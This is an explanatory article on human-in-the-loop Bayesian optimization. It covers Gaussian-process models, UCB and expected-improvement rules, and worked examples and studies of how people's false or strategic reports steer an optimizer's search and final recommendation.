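# Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization when a person supplies the function values

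## How the loop works and what it assumes about the person

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the input that maximizes a function f, called the objective function, when each evaluation takes substantial time or money. No formula for f is available, so an algorithm can only pick an input x, obtain the value there, and use the values it has so far to decide which input to try next. The method suits problems where one evaluation means training a neural network, simulating an engine part, or running a materials experiment that can take days to weeks (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*).

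In human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization, the algorithm proposes a design, a device setting or a recipe, and a person tries it and supplies the function value as a number. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons, wearable interfaces, touch displays and design tools among the applications. It says Bayesian optimization is used because the objective can be measured only through demanding user evaluations, and this method needs fewer of them than others do.

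A team at Google used Bayesian optimization in 2017 to improve chocolate chip cookies. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues) describes how Google's optimization software, Vizier, proposed amounts of sugar, salt, vanilla and other ingredients. Bakers made the cookies, volunteers tasted and scored them, and the scores went back into the software, which proposed new recipes. The project tried 144 recipes in two cities. Here x is a recipe and f(x) is how good the tasters find it. A request for the value at x is a query, and the score returned is the report, y. Whether y equals f(x) depends on the tasters, and the algorithm has no other source to check their scores against.

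Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues took greater care over the tasting in a more recent food project, described in *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026). They searched for recipes for plant-based yogurt and cottage cheese. Five trained panelists scored attributes such as creaminess and tanginess from 0 to 15, and a formula converted the distance between these scores and a set of target scores into one number, with 1 for an exact match. The yogurt search started from a recipe that scored 0.767 and reached 0.992 within 30 further recipes.

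### One cycle of the search

A search usually opens with a few queries that no model has chosen. Google's first six recipes fell at random across the permitted ranges, and the yogurt project spread its first two batches evenly over the space of possible recipes. After that the algorithm repeats a cycle, which Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, write as a loop of a few lines:

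1. Fit a probabilistic model to all the reports so far. The model gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every possible recipe, including those that nobody has baked.
2. Compute a score for each candidate from its estimate and its uncertainty, and find the candidate with the highest score. The rule that produces the score is the acquisition function. This step needs no baking, so the computer can compare thousands of candidates.
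3. Ask the person for the value at that candidate.
4. Add the new pair (x, y) to the data and go back to the first step.

The cycle stops when the budget runs out or the result is good enough. Someone then has to choose a final recipe, and the two natural candidates are the one with the highest reported score and the one with the highest score estimated by the model. These can differ widely. In Pittsburgh, the top-rated cookie had 108 grams of sugar to 167 grams of flour, while the optimum of the model fitted to all the Pittsburgh scores had 262 grams of sugar.

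### The Gaussian process

The model in the first step is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under a Gaussian process, the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients define it. One is a mean function, which is the estimate before any reports arrive and which most presentations set to zero. The other is the kernel, k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

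k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls off with distance. With ℓ = 1, inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, those two units apart 0.14, and those three units apart 0.01. The kernel lets a tasting of one cookie provide information about a cookie with slightly more sugar. It also determines how far the influence of a wrong score spreads. Other kernels, such as the Matérn family, serve the same purpose but allow for rougher functions.

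Suppose the algorithm has t reports, collected in a vector **y**. Let K be the t × t table of kernel values between the inputs already queried, let **k**(x) be the list of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x, and let σₙ² be the variance of the noise in the reports. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean μ(x) and the posterior variance σ²(x) are:

μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **y**

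σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

The first line is a weighted sum of the reports. A report gets more weight when its input is close to x, and less when the noise variance is high or other reports nearby already provide similar information. The second line is the prior variance at x minus the reduction due to the queries, and its square root is the posterior standard deviation σ(x).

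### Choosing the next query

An acquisition function has to settle how much weight to give the estimate and how much to give the uncertainty. Querying where the estimate is high is exploitation, and querying where the uncertainty is high is exploration. A search that only exploits tends to settle on the first decent recipe and refine it, possibly missing a much better one elsewhere. Pure exploration maps the whole space, including regions that the reports have already shown to be poor. The upper confidence bound, or UCB, makes the trade explicit:

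UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

With κ = 0 the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest estimate, and as κ grows it gives more weight to what it has not yet tried. One can read UCB as an optimistic guess at each candidate's value, with the algorithm querying the candidate whose guess is highest. If that guess was about right, the search has found a good recipe, and if it was too high, the person's report lowers it and the search moves elsewhere.

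Google's cookie project used a different rule, expected improvement. Let m be the best value found so far. The improvement at x is f(x) − m if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaging over the model's distribution for f(x) gives:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − m) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), where Z = (μ(x) − m) / σ(x)

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term favors a high estimate and the second favors high uncertainty, so this rule also balances exploitation against exploration, but without a κ to set. Noise makes m harder to define, because the highest report so far may be high by luck, and the search would then be trying to beat an inflated value. Brochu and colleagues therefore take m to be the highest posterior mean among the inputs already queried. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their best final scores tend to be too high for the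 same reason, since each is the highest of many single tastings.

Researchers judge a search by its regret. If x* is the best input, the regret of a query at x is f(x*) − f(x), the shortfall from the best possible value. The sum over all queries is the cumulative regret, which matters when bad trials are themselves unpleasant, as they are for someone who has to eat every cookie. If only the final recipe matters, the relevant measure is that recipe's regret. For a version of UCB in which κ grows slowly with the number of queries, the average regret per query provably tends to zero with high probability if the kernel is reasonably smooth. The proof assumes that each report is the true value plus noise that averages to zero. Because regret depends on the true values f rather than the reports y, nobody can compute it from a person's reports alone.

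### What the observation model assumes of a person

The step from f(x) to y needs a model of its own. In the usual one,

y = f(x) + ε

where ε is a random error with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a variance σₙ² that is the same for every query, and where each error is independent of the others. Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, a textbook, calls this part of the set-up the observation model. It came from settings with sensors and simulators, and it is a fair description of many of them. Applied to a person, it makes some strong claims. Thomas and colleagues state the equation outright for their tasting panel, with ε standing for differences between panelists and between sessions.

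The equation includes only the value at x and random error, so it assumes that a taster's answer doesn't depend on a wish to please the baker, a neighbor's score, or what the taster would like to try next. Google asked its volunteers not to compare scores, although they could still see each other's score sheets. The yogurt panelists sat in separate booths and did not talk during the session. They judged how strong an attribute was against a reference sample, not how much they liked the product. Both projects tried to make tasters act much like measuring instruments. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, object to treating users as "passive oracles", because some will deliberately give a false value to influence later queries.

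The loop also assumes that f does not change over time. If a recipe's value changes between Monday and Friday, reports from the two days describe different functions. Kochanski and colleagues wrote that the best amount of sugar might depend on how tired and hungry the tasters were, which was one of their reasons for not seeking a very precise optimum. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may even change what they are looking for during a search.

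When several people answer, f has to mean something like their average, so it changes when the group changes. After the cookie project moved from Pittsburgh to Mountain View, California, the sugar in the model's best recipe fell from 262 grams to 90, and the cayenne pepper fell from a quarter of a teaspoon to almost none. Tastes in the two offices may well differ, but the baking process and the setting also changed (Pittsburgh held explicit tastings among colleagues, while in California the cookies were an ordinary lunchtime dessert), so the study cannot show how much of the difference is due to taste.

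Scores have to keep the same meaning throughout a study. After the first day in Pittsburgh, two tasters complained that a five-point scale was too coarse, and the team switched to seven points. A score of 2, previously the top mark, was now one below it. Pooling the old and new scores without adjustment would have made the later recipes look different for reasons unrelated to taste. The team instead started a new study and carried over what it had learned with a method that ignores any shift or positive rescaling between studies. That works if the scoring changes at a known time, but not if a taster gradually grows stricter over an afternoon. In Pittsburgh, the tasters scored each cookie relative to a control cookie, which gave them a fixed reference, but the California cafeterias had no practical way to offer one. The yogurt panel had a briefing before each session, a printed scale, and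 a reference sample that panelists re-tasted between products. Its routine for fatigue was to pause, cleanse the palate, taste the reference again, and resume.

The assumption that noise is equal everywhere can fail when some recipes have more tasters than others. If a recipe's report is the average of its tasters' scores, and their errors are independent, an average over 40 people has half the noise of an average over 10. Popular or well-placed cookies would then get more reliable reports than the rest. A single rater's noise may also vary, since someone could plausibly recognize a terrible cookie every time and still waver between two good ones. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the tasters share, such as those caused by a hot room or a stale batch.

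The mathematics can accommodate errors that break these assumptions. Garnett allows the noise to vary with x and the errors to be correlated, and shows how to correct for errors whose average is known but not zero. In each case someone has to specify how the errors behave, which is the hard part when they come from a person. Ou and colleagues doubt that people are good at absolute judgments, which is one reason some systems ask for comparisons instead of numbers. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing the noise equation with a model of the user as an agent with limited computing power, whose answers aim to change what the algorithm infers.

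### What one false report does

The reports **y** appear in the formula for the posterior mean but not in the one for the posterior variance. If the kernel settings and the noise variance are fixed, the uncertainty at every point depends only on where the queries were. Garnett notes that a single measurement shrinks the uncertainty by a factor that depends on the correlation, "but not on the value observed". A surprising answer moves the estimate further than an expected one but leaves the same uncertainty, so a false report reduces uncertainty as much as a true one would.

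A small example shows the consequences. Take three recipes that differ in the amount of one ingredient, x = 0, 1 and 2. The prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation better than the model expected. The kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the acquisition function is UCB with κ = 2. The taster has tried x = 0 and reported y. With one report the formulas reduce to

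μ(x) = k(x, 0) y / 1.01

σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01

At x = 1 the kernel value is 0.607, so the posterior mean is 0.60y and the posterior standard deviation is 0.797. At x = 2 the kernel value is 0.135, so the mean is 0.13y and the standard deviation is 0.991. The taster's report reduces the standard deviation by 90% at x = 0, 20% at x = 1, and less than 1% at x = 2, whatever value the taster gave. Adding two standard deviations to each mean gives the scores below, rounded at the end of the calculation.

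| Candidate | UCB after a report y | If y = 1 | If y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.99y + 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| x = 1 | 0.60y + 1.59 | 2.20 | 1.89 |
| x = 2 | 0.13y + 1.98 | 2.12 | 2.05 |

Suppose the true value at x = 0 is 1. An honest taster reports 1, and the next query goes to x = 1, close to a recipe that did well. A taster who reports 0.5 sends the next query to x = 2 instead, because the lower value makes recipes near x = 0 less promising than the untested recipe further away. The two candidate queries score equally when the taster reports y ≈ 0.83. If the true value is 0.5 but a polite taster reports 1, the search stays near a mediocre recipe when it should have moved on.

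A false report changes the next query only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the truth. Reports of 1 and 0.9, for example, both lead to x = 1. The threshold depends on the acquisition function. Under UCB it is proportional to κ, at about 0.41 for κ = 1 and 1.24 for κ = 3. The true report of 1 and the false report of 0.5 therefore both lead to x = 1 when κ = 1, and both lead to x = 2 when κ = 3. Expected improvement, with m set to the posterior mean at x = 0, also puts the threshold near 0.41, so the false report of 0.5 would again leave the next query unchanged. How much damage a misreport does therefore depends partly on settings that the taster never sees.

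To measure the effect of the error, suppose the true values at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1.5 and 0.2. With truthful reports, the search finds the best recipe on its second query, with a cumulative regret of 0.5. After the false report, the second query goes to x = 2, where the regret is 1.3, and the total comes to 1.8. If the taster then reports truthfully, the third query goes to x = 1, so the false report has delayed the best recipe by one tasting. That is about the longest delay possible with three candidates. With a budget of two tastings, though, the search would have missed the best recipe. If the values at x = 1 and x = 2 were swapped, the same false report would have helped by sending the search to the best recipe sooner.

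The model's estimate remains wrong after the misdirected query. After a report of 0.5, the model puts the value at x = 0 at 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The truth, 1, is five standard deviations away, which makes it nearly impossible under the model. Because the uncertainty at x = 0 is now small, UCB adds little exploration bonus there, and the algorithm is slow to query it again. A larger noise variance would reduce this problem. If it were 1 instead of 0.01, the estimate would be 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the truth would be only about one standard deviation away. But the model would discount honest reports just as much, so the search would need many more tastings to reach the same precision.

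### When the reports also set the kernel

In practice few people know the right length scale, prior variance or noise variance in advance. The usual procedure is to collect a few reports and choose the settings under which those reports are most probable. This means maximizing

log p(**y**) = −½ **y**ᵀC⁻¹**y** − ½ log |C| − (t/2) log 2π, where C = K + σₙ²I

When the model's settings are learned from the reports, the reports affect the posterior standard deviation. In the yogurt project's simulated tests, the default model of the software library BoTorch learned one noise level from the data and applied it to every recipe.

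Refitting the prior variance changes the next query in the three-recipe example. With the length scale and noise variance fixed, the prior variance that makes a single report y most probable is y² − 0.01. For a report of 0.5, the prior variance drops from 1 to 0.24, and the posterior standard deviation at x = 2 drops from 0.99 to 0.49. The UCB scores become 1.08 at x = 1 and 1.04 at x = 2, so the next query goes to x = 1 after all. One report is too little data to fit a variance, but the mechanism is general. If a taster halves every score, the refitted model looks like an honest taster's model of a function half as tall, with its maximum in the same place. A distortion that is the same everywhere is therefore mostly harmless once the settings adapt to it, but one that varies between recipes or over time is harder to correct for.

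Inconsistent answers can change the fitted settings in two ways. If a taster gives the same cookie a 1 today and a 0 tomorrow, the fitted noise variance rises and so does the posterior standard deviation, which makes the algorithm more likely to return to places it has already tried. If the two scores belong to slightly different cookies, the cause could be noise, or f may really change that fast. The fit may then shorten the length scale, so that each score carries information about fewer recipes and the search has to sample more of the recipe space. A dozen scores are often too few to tell which explanation is right. Asking for the same recipe twice helps to separate them, and Thomas and colleagues suggest replicating a recipe early on to estimate the noise. Their own panel data could not provide this check within a session because the project kept only the aggregated scores.

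Repeated tastings cannot reveal that a taster is consistently wrong. Suppose a taster thinks sugar is unhealthy and marks down every cookie in proportion to its sugar, changing the score by b(x). The reported scores then follow f(x) + b(x), which is about as smooth as f itself. The kernel fits this function well, repeated tastings agree, and the estimated noise is low. The algorithm then finds the maximum of f + b, with a small posterior standard deviation around it.

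## An experiment in which people answered untruthfully to guide the search

Colella and colleagues studied people who deliberately gave false values to help the optimizer, and found that the search usually went better as a result. They call this "steering." They give the example of someone who did not enjoy the first *Hobbit* film but marks it as liked, hoping that a recommender will offer more fantasy like it.

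The experiment used one-dimensional functions. Each of 21 participants saw the curve of a randomly generated function f, and the optimizer had to find its highest point without access to the curve. The optimizer chose a position x using a UCB rule and marked it with a vertical line. The participant then clicked at some height on the plot, and the optimizer treated that height as f(x). The screen also showed the optimizer's posterior mean and an uncertainty band, which changed after every click, so participants could learn how their reports affected the model. Participants completed 10 trials of 10 queries each in the first session and 20 trials of 5 queries each in the second, with five practice trials before each session. Every trial had a new function and a random first query.

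The score was the highest true value among the points queried so far, on a scale from 0 at the function's minimum to 100 at its maximum. The heights the participant reported did not count towards it. For comparison, the researchers ran the same optimizer on the same functions, from the same first queries, and gave it the true values. They averaged this baseline over 25 runs for each trial.

The participants were 25 to 35 years old, and 18 had a background in computer science, technology or engineering. Nine rated their knowledge of Gaussian processes as good. They were therefore not typical users. Each participant received a movie ticket for taking part.

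### How an inflated report moves the search

Colella and colleagues give an example of steering in which the third query of a trial falls near a local peak. If the participant reports the true height, the optimizer's best estimate of the maximum stays close to that peak, but if the participant exaggerates it, the next query goes left into a region with no observations.

An inflated report can move the search away from a local peak, even though a high report kept the search nearby in the three-recipe example, because here the query lies between the peak and an unexplored region. The kernel spreads the inflated value to both sides of the query. On the peak's side, earlier reports already fix the estimate, so it hardly moves. On the unexplored side, no nearby reports constrain the estimate, so it rises while the uncertainty stays as large as it was. UCB adds the estimate and the uncertainty,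 so the unexplored side can score higher than the peak.

An example with four candidates, x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, illustrates this. Their true values are 0.6, 1.3, 0.5 and 1, so the maximum is at x = 1 and x = 3 is a lower, local peak. The kernel and noise variance are the same as in the three-recipe example, but κ is now 1. The optimizer has received an honest report of 1 at x = 3 and now queries x = 2. The table gives each candidate's UCB score after each of three possible answers.

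| Report at x = 2 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.09 | x = 3 |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.09 | x = 1 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 1.10 | x = 2 |

After the honest answer, the optimizer queries the local peak at x = 3 again. It keeps doing so as long as the reports are honest and κ stays at 1, because further reports of 1 there never bring that candidate's score below the others. The false answer of 1.2 raises the posterior mean at x = 1 from 0.05 to 0.62 and leaves the standard deviation there at 0.74, so the optimizer next queries x = 1, the true maximum.

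The answer of 2 is a lie in the same direction, but it is too big. It makes x = 2 look like the best candidate, so the optimizer returns there even though it is the worst of the four. Any answer between about 0.86 and 1.65 sends the search to x = 1. The participant cannot calculate these limits and has to judge them from the display.

The same research group treated the problem formally in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018). The paper gives an example in which a false "yes" to a poor option leads a learning algorithm towards the higher of two peaks.

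### What the participants achieved

Participants scored higher than the baseline overall (t(599) = 4.1, p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster from query to query (t(596) = 2.2, p = 0.031). Both results come from regressions that allow each participant a different average level. As a cruder check, 19 of the 21 participants did better than the baseline. If people and the baseline were equally good, the chance of 19 or more doing better would be about 1 in 9,000. Colella and colleagues plot the size of the advantage but do not state it in points, so its practical value is harder to judge than its existence.

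Two participants did worse than the baseline. In the questionnaire afterwards, one said they had not understood the task. The other had given random answers in some sessions to see how the system would behave.

The researchers measured steering on a scale from 0, for a truthful report, to 100, for the largest deviation that the height of the interface allowed. The average was 19.7, with a standard deviation of 26.1 and a skewness of 1.75. When scores cannot fall below zero, have a standard deviation larger than their mean, and have a long upper tail, the typical score is usually well below the average. Participants therefore probably gave many reports that were close to the truth and a smaller number of large lies, although Colella and colleagues write that most responses were far from the true values. The scale records only the size of the deviation, so a careless click or a random answer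 counts as steering just as a planned one does.

Participants who rated their knowledge of Gaussian processes at 4 or 5 out of 5 did not score higher overall than the rest (t(51) = −0.4). Expertise did interact with the number of queries (t(289) = 2.0, p = 0.042), which the researchers think could mean that experienced participants reach similar scores in fewer steps. The evidence for this interaction is weak, because the groups had only nine and twelve people and the p-value is close to 0.05.

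The display seems to have mattered more. In a small pilot that did not show the history of reports, the posterior mean or the uncertainty band, participants were much less able to steer the search. Colella and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, but the result makes sense, since a person who cannot see the model has little basis for predicting how a lie will affect it. The simulated users in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* likewise did well only when they understood the optimizer.

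### Whether steering caused the higher scores

No group of participants was told to answer truthfully, but the baseline provides a similar comparison. The optimizer, the functions and the first queries were the same for people and for the baseline, so participants could change the score only through their reports. Someone who reported every height exactly would have reproduced the baseline, apart from random variation in the software. The higher scores must therefore have come from untrue reports.

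It is harder to show that they came from planning. An optimizer that keeps returning to a local peak, as in the four-candidate example, may need only a disturbance to get away from it, and random errors would sometimes provide one. The experiment had no baseline that received random errors as large as the participants' own. If such a baseline did as well as the participants, their strategy would have contributed nothing. The pilot counts against random error as the explanation, but its observation came without numbers. The participant who sometimes answered at random and finished below the baseline is also evidence against it, but from only one person.

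The experiment also used only one optimizer as its baseline, and a more exploratory one might have left less room for improvement. In the four-candidate example, raising κ from 1 to 2 is enough to keep the search from getting stuck when the person answers truthfully. After the true report of 0.5, the search queries x = 0 and then x = 1, reaching the maximum only one query later than it does with the well-chosen lie. How much people gain by steering therefore depends partly on how well the optimizer performs with truthful answers.

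Colella and colleagues also plotted scores against the amount of steering and found that moderate steering went with the best results. The four-candidate example offers a possible reason, since a small lie there changes nothing and a very large one traps the search at the wrong point. But the plot cannot establish that moderate steering caused the better results, because participants chose how much to steer and their reasons varied from trial to trial. They had little reason to lie when the optimizer was already heading for the peak. After several lies had failed, they may have tried bigger ones, in which case poor progress would have caused the heavy steering. An experiment that randomly assigned participants a limit on how far they could depart from the truth would settle whether moderate steering improves results.

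Users could also steer the optimizer after it has found the maximum. In an online demo of the study's system, Colella and colleagues tell users to keep the optimizer at the maximum once it gets there. To do this, users may have to report a value higher than the true one, even though no further report can raise the score at that stage.

The demo's instructions also invite people to steer the search. Users may give the exact height or "any other value" they think will help more, although the question on the study's screen asked simply for the height of the curve. Participants may not have read exactly this wording, because the demo is a slightly modified version of the original. It has 15 scored trials of ten queries each, while the paper reports 10 trials. If participants did read something similar, the experiment measured how well people steer when they have permission, and it offers little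 evidence of how often they steer unasked.

A randomized experiment with a music player provides better evidence on that question. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the behavior of 657 people who listened to songs and could like, dislike or skip them. Some participants were told beforehand that an algorithm would give particular weight to their likes and dislikes, others were told that it would use how long they listened, and a third group received no such information. In fact the software picked the songs at random for everyone, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they believed. Those told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those told about listening time. In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more ratings on average than people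 who did not.

People adapt their feedback to the algorithm they think they are dealing with, even when nobody suggests it. An extra "like" for a song that someone likes is not a false report, but some participants said in a survey that they ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it, which is misleading feedback meant to steer the algorithm. Because the songs were random, Cen and colleagues could not measure whether the behavior got anyone better music. Their experiment has the control groups that Colella and colleagues' study lacks, but it shows only that people change their reports, while Colella and colleagues have evidence that false reports can improve a search.

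### Knowing the answer in advance

The participants in the steering study could see the maximum from the start. If they had been allowed to point at it, one query would have been enough. The experiment therefore measured how well people can communicate a location they already know when they can only give one number at a time, at points the optimizer chooses.

A cookie taster, by contrast, learns how good a recipe is by eating it and has at most a hunch about recipes nobody has baked. Someone who inflates a score because they think more cinnamon would be better is relying on that hunch, and if it is wrong, the lie wastes tastings and leaves a false score in the data. The *Hobbit* viewer falls between the two, knowing which genre to ask for but not which films are good. Peltola and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own work, noting that a user in human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization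 may not know the goal exactly. If the person does know the best input, letting them enter it would be simpler than having them steer the optimizer to it.

An earlier experiment reversed the roles. Borji and Itti (2013), in *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, asked 23 students to find the maximum of a hidden function in as few clicks as possible. The students clicked on a blank screen to choose each position x, and the computer then showed them the function's true height there. They also decided when to stop. They gained points if they had found the maximum by then, lost points if they hadn't, and lost one point for every click. Over 25 functions, they found the maximum in 74% of trials, with an average of 12.8 clicks.

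Borji and Itti ran 24 optimization algorithms on the same functions. When accuracy and number of clicks count equally, none matched the students, though Bayesian optimization with UCB or expected improvement was among the closest. In a later experiment, 19 other students tended to make about their first six clicks where a Gaussian process would be uncertain, and their later clicks moved towards points where its estimate was high.

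These students could not steer the search with untruthful answers, because the values came from the function. They also had no more information about the curve than an algorithm would, so they had no basis for steering. They succeeded by choosing well where to look. In the study by Colella and colleagues, the optimizer made that choice, and people contributed knowledge of the function. The results are compatible, but neither directly supports the other.

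Colella and colleagues cite Borji and Itti for the idea that human search resembles UCB. If it does, people might find a UCB optimizer fairly easy to predict, which would help them steer it. This is a reasonable guess, but Borji and Itti tested only how people choose their own next point, not how well they predict where a machine will go after a false report. Reviewers of Borji and Itti's paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where it appeared, also questioned the resemblance. One pointed out that students could tell from a dot's height on the screen roughly how far it was from the top, a cue that the algorithms lacked. Borji and Itti had shifted the plots up and down at random to weaken the cue, but conceded in their reply that some of it remained. Another reviewer objected that predicting where people click does not show that their minds use anything like a Gaussian process.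 *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans* (2021) looks for the cause of a mismatch between human search and Bayesian optimization in how the standard method models the function and its uncertainty.

### A good point and a false model

The score in the steering study rewarded participants for getting the optimizer to query a high point, regardless of what the optimizer's model looked like afterwards. A search can therefore score well and still end with a badly wrong estimate of f.

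The four-candidate example shows how much the search's score can differ from the true value of the point it recommends. Suppose the participant falsely reports 1.2 at x = 2, the optimizer moves to x = 1, the participant gives the true value of 1.3 there, and the search ends. The model now overestimates x = 2 by 0.7, but its highest estimate is at x = 1, which is the right answer. If the false report had been 1.5, the optimizer would still have queried x = 1 next, and the search would still have scored 100. But the model's highest estimate would then be at x = 2, so the search would recommend the candidate with the lowest true value of the four, which is 0 on the study's scale.

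Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) gives the two usual ways of choosing a final answer, which are to take the point with the highest report or the point with the highest posterior mean. After a false report of 1.5 at x = 2, both give the wrong answer, x = 2. The participant could correct this if there were more queries. The optimizer would go back to x = 2 next, and a true report of 0.5 would average with the earlier 1.5 to give an estimate of about 1, below the estimate at x = 1. A person who steers the search with false reports may therefore have to use later queries to correct them.

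*Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) distinguishes simple regret, the shortfall of the best point queried, from inference regret, the shortfall of the point that the algorithm finally recommends. The distinction matters mainly when values are noisy, because exact values show which queried point was best. Kim and colleagues illustrate a search that concentrates its queries around the true maximum but still recommends a false peak that noise created in a thinly explored region. Colella and colleagues' score is a rescaled version of simple regret. They do not report where the optimizer's estimate was highest at the end of each trial, so their results do not show how steering affected the recommendation. Participants who followed the instruction to hold the optimizer at the maximum may well have left the highest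 estimate there.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing some of the optimizer's choices with queries spread across the whole space, so that no region keeps a false peak for lack of data. Their guarantee assumes that errors average to zero, so it does not cover a person who deliberately inflates reports in one region. Extra queries there would still help if that person had since returned to telling the truth.

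False reports become a problem when the software picks the design, or when someone uses the fitted model for another purpose, such as predicting the value of untested recipes or speeding up a second search. People who make the final choice themselves can ignore the software's recommendation. The participants in the study could see the curve and would have recognized the best point whatever the optimizer recommended, and a baker may remember that the seventh batch was the best. The *Hobbit* viewer may get the fantasy films they wanted, but the recommender has also recorded that they liked a film they disliked, and will use that record to choose what to offer next.

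## A simulation of people who misjudge the optimizer

Before giving a false report, a person has to guess how the optimizer will react. Participants in the steering study could base that guess on a display of the optimizer's estimates, which few everyday systems provide. Katt and Kaski, in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, simulated people who guess from either correct or incorrect beliefs about the optimizer. Steering lowered regret when those beliefs were correct and raised it when they were incorrect.

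### A person as a belief and a goal

Katt and Kaski describe a person by three things: the true function f, a belief about the optimizer's model, and a goal for the state of that model. For each answer y that they could give to a query x, the person imagines how the optimizer's model would look afterwards and scores the result. Answers with higher scores are more likely:

P(y | x, D, f) ∝ exp(τ U(p_AI(D + (x, y)), f))

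D is the list of earlier queries and reports, p_AI is the optimizer's model as the person imagines it, and U is the score. This is a Boltzmann choice rule. With τ = 0 the person answers at random, and as τ grows they give the best-scoring answer more consistently. In the Bayesian optimization experiment, the score is

U = −| argmax f(x) − argmax μ_AI(x) |

where μ_AI is the posterior mean that the person imagines. The person wants the optimizer's highest estimate to sit where the true maximum is. This goal concerns the optimizer's recommendation, whereas the steering study scored people on the points that the optimizer queried.

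This score does not include f(x), the value at the queried point. Someone who follows the rule exactly answers according to where the maximum is, and the quality of the queried item makes no difference unless it is the maximum. An optimizer that accounted for this could learn the location of the maximum from the reports, but nothing about its height.

The reports also stop being independent of each other given f. Under the usual noise equation, anyone who knows f(x) can predict the report at x as well as possible, and earlier reports add nothing. Under the Boltzmann rule, the best answer depends on what the optimizer's model already looks like, which depends on every earlier query and report. A taster might inflate a cookie's score in the second round to move a wrong estimate and score the same cookie truthfully in the eighth, when the estimate is already right. The posterior over functions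 becomes

p(f | D) ∝ p(f) ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D₍<ᵢ₎, f)

where D₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before report i. The order of the reports now matters. The simple formulas for the posterior mean and variance no longer apply either, because they need normally distributed errors.

### Right and wrong beliefs about the optimizer

The fuller account of the simulation appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). A UCB optimizer with a Gaussian process searched for the maximum of Zhou, a standard test function. It received the true values in one condition and the simulated person's reports in the other two. The person had a correct belief about the optimizer's prior in one of those two conditions and a wrong belief in the other. Compared with using true values, regret was much lower when the person's belief was correct and higher when it was wrong. Katt and Kaski plot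 these results as curves but don't give the size of the differences in numbers.

The four-candidate example from the previous section shows how a wrong belief can do this. There, an answer at x = 2 had to fall between about 0.86 and 1.65 to send the next query to the maximum at x = 1. Suppose the person has that aim but believes the optimizer's prior standard deviation is 2 when it is 1. They will overestimate the exploration bonus at x = 1 and calculate that any answer between about 1.2 and 5.9 will work, although answers above about 1.65 are too high.

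| Person | Report at x = 2 | Next query | Regret of that query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.5 | x = 3 | 0.3 |
| Steers with the correct belief | 1.2 | x = 1 | 0 |
| Steers with the wrong belief | 2 | x = 2 | 0.8 |

The choice of goal also matters. By Katt and Kaski's score, the answers 1.2 and 2 are equally good here, because both put the highest estimate at x = 2, one step from the true maximum. But only 1.2 makes the optimizer query the maximum next. A person who looks one report ahead, and only at the estimate, can miss this difference.

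The simulation shows that a person who steers the optimizer while misunderstanding how it works can get worse results than one who reports values honestly. How often this happens with real people is unknown, because the simulated person knew where the maximum was and followed a rule that nobody has fitted to human reports. Katt and Kaski write on their poster that some of the simulated behavior is not intuitive and that the realism of the user models needs more study.

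They also propose a remedy, which is to replace the noise equation with the Boltzmann rule, compute the posterior given above, and apply UCB to it. They report no test of this remedy. In their poster, they describe the optimizer in the experiment as a "plain AI", call the new posterior a preliminary idea, and list how to approximate it as an open question. The results therefore concern how steering affects an optimizer that takes reports at face value. The remedy also assumes that the optimizer knows the person's goal and what the person believes about the optimizer, and the second assumption is hardest to meet when the person is misinformed.

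In a separate experiment, simulated users chose which items to label yes or no for a recommender system that learned from the labels. Random choices worked well, and some deliberate strategies did about as well. The system learned much more slowly when users labeled their favorites and the items just below the line between liked and disliked, a strategy that Alon and colleagues' volume describes as quite reasonable. The poster instead describes the harmful strategy as labeling the best and worst items. The experiment shows that a person's choice of items can also mislead a system, but it has little bearing on a search where the algorithm chooses the items.

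### A learner that expects steering

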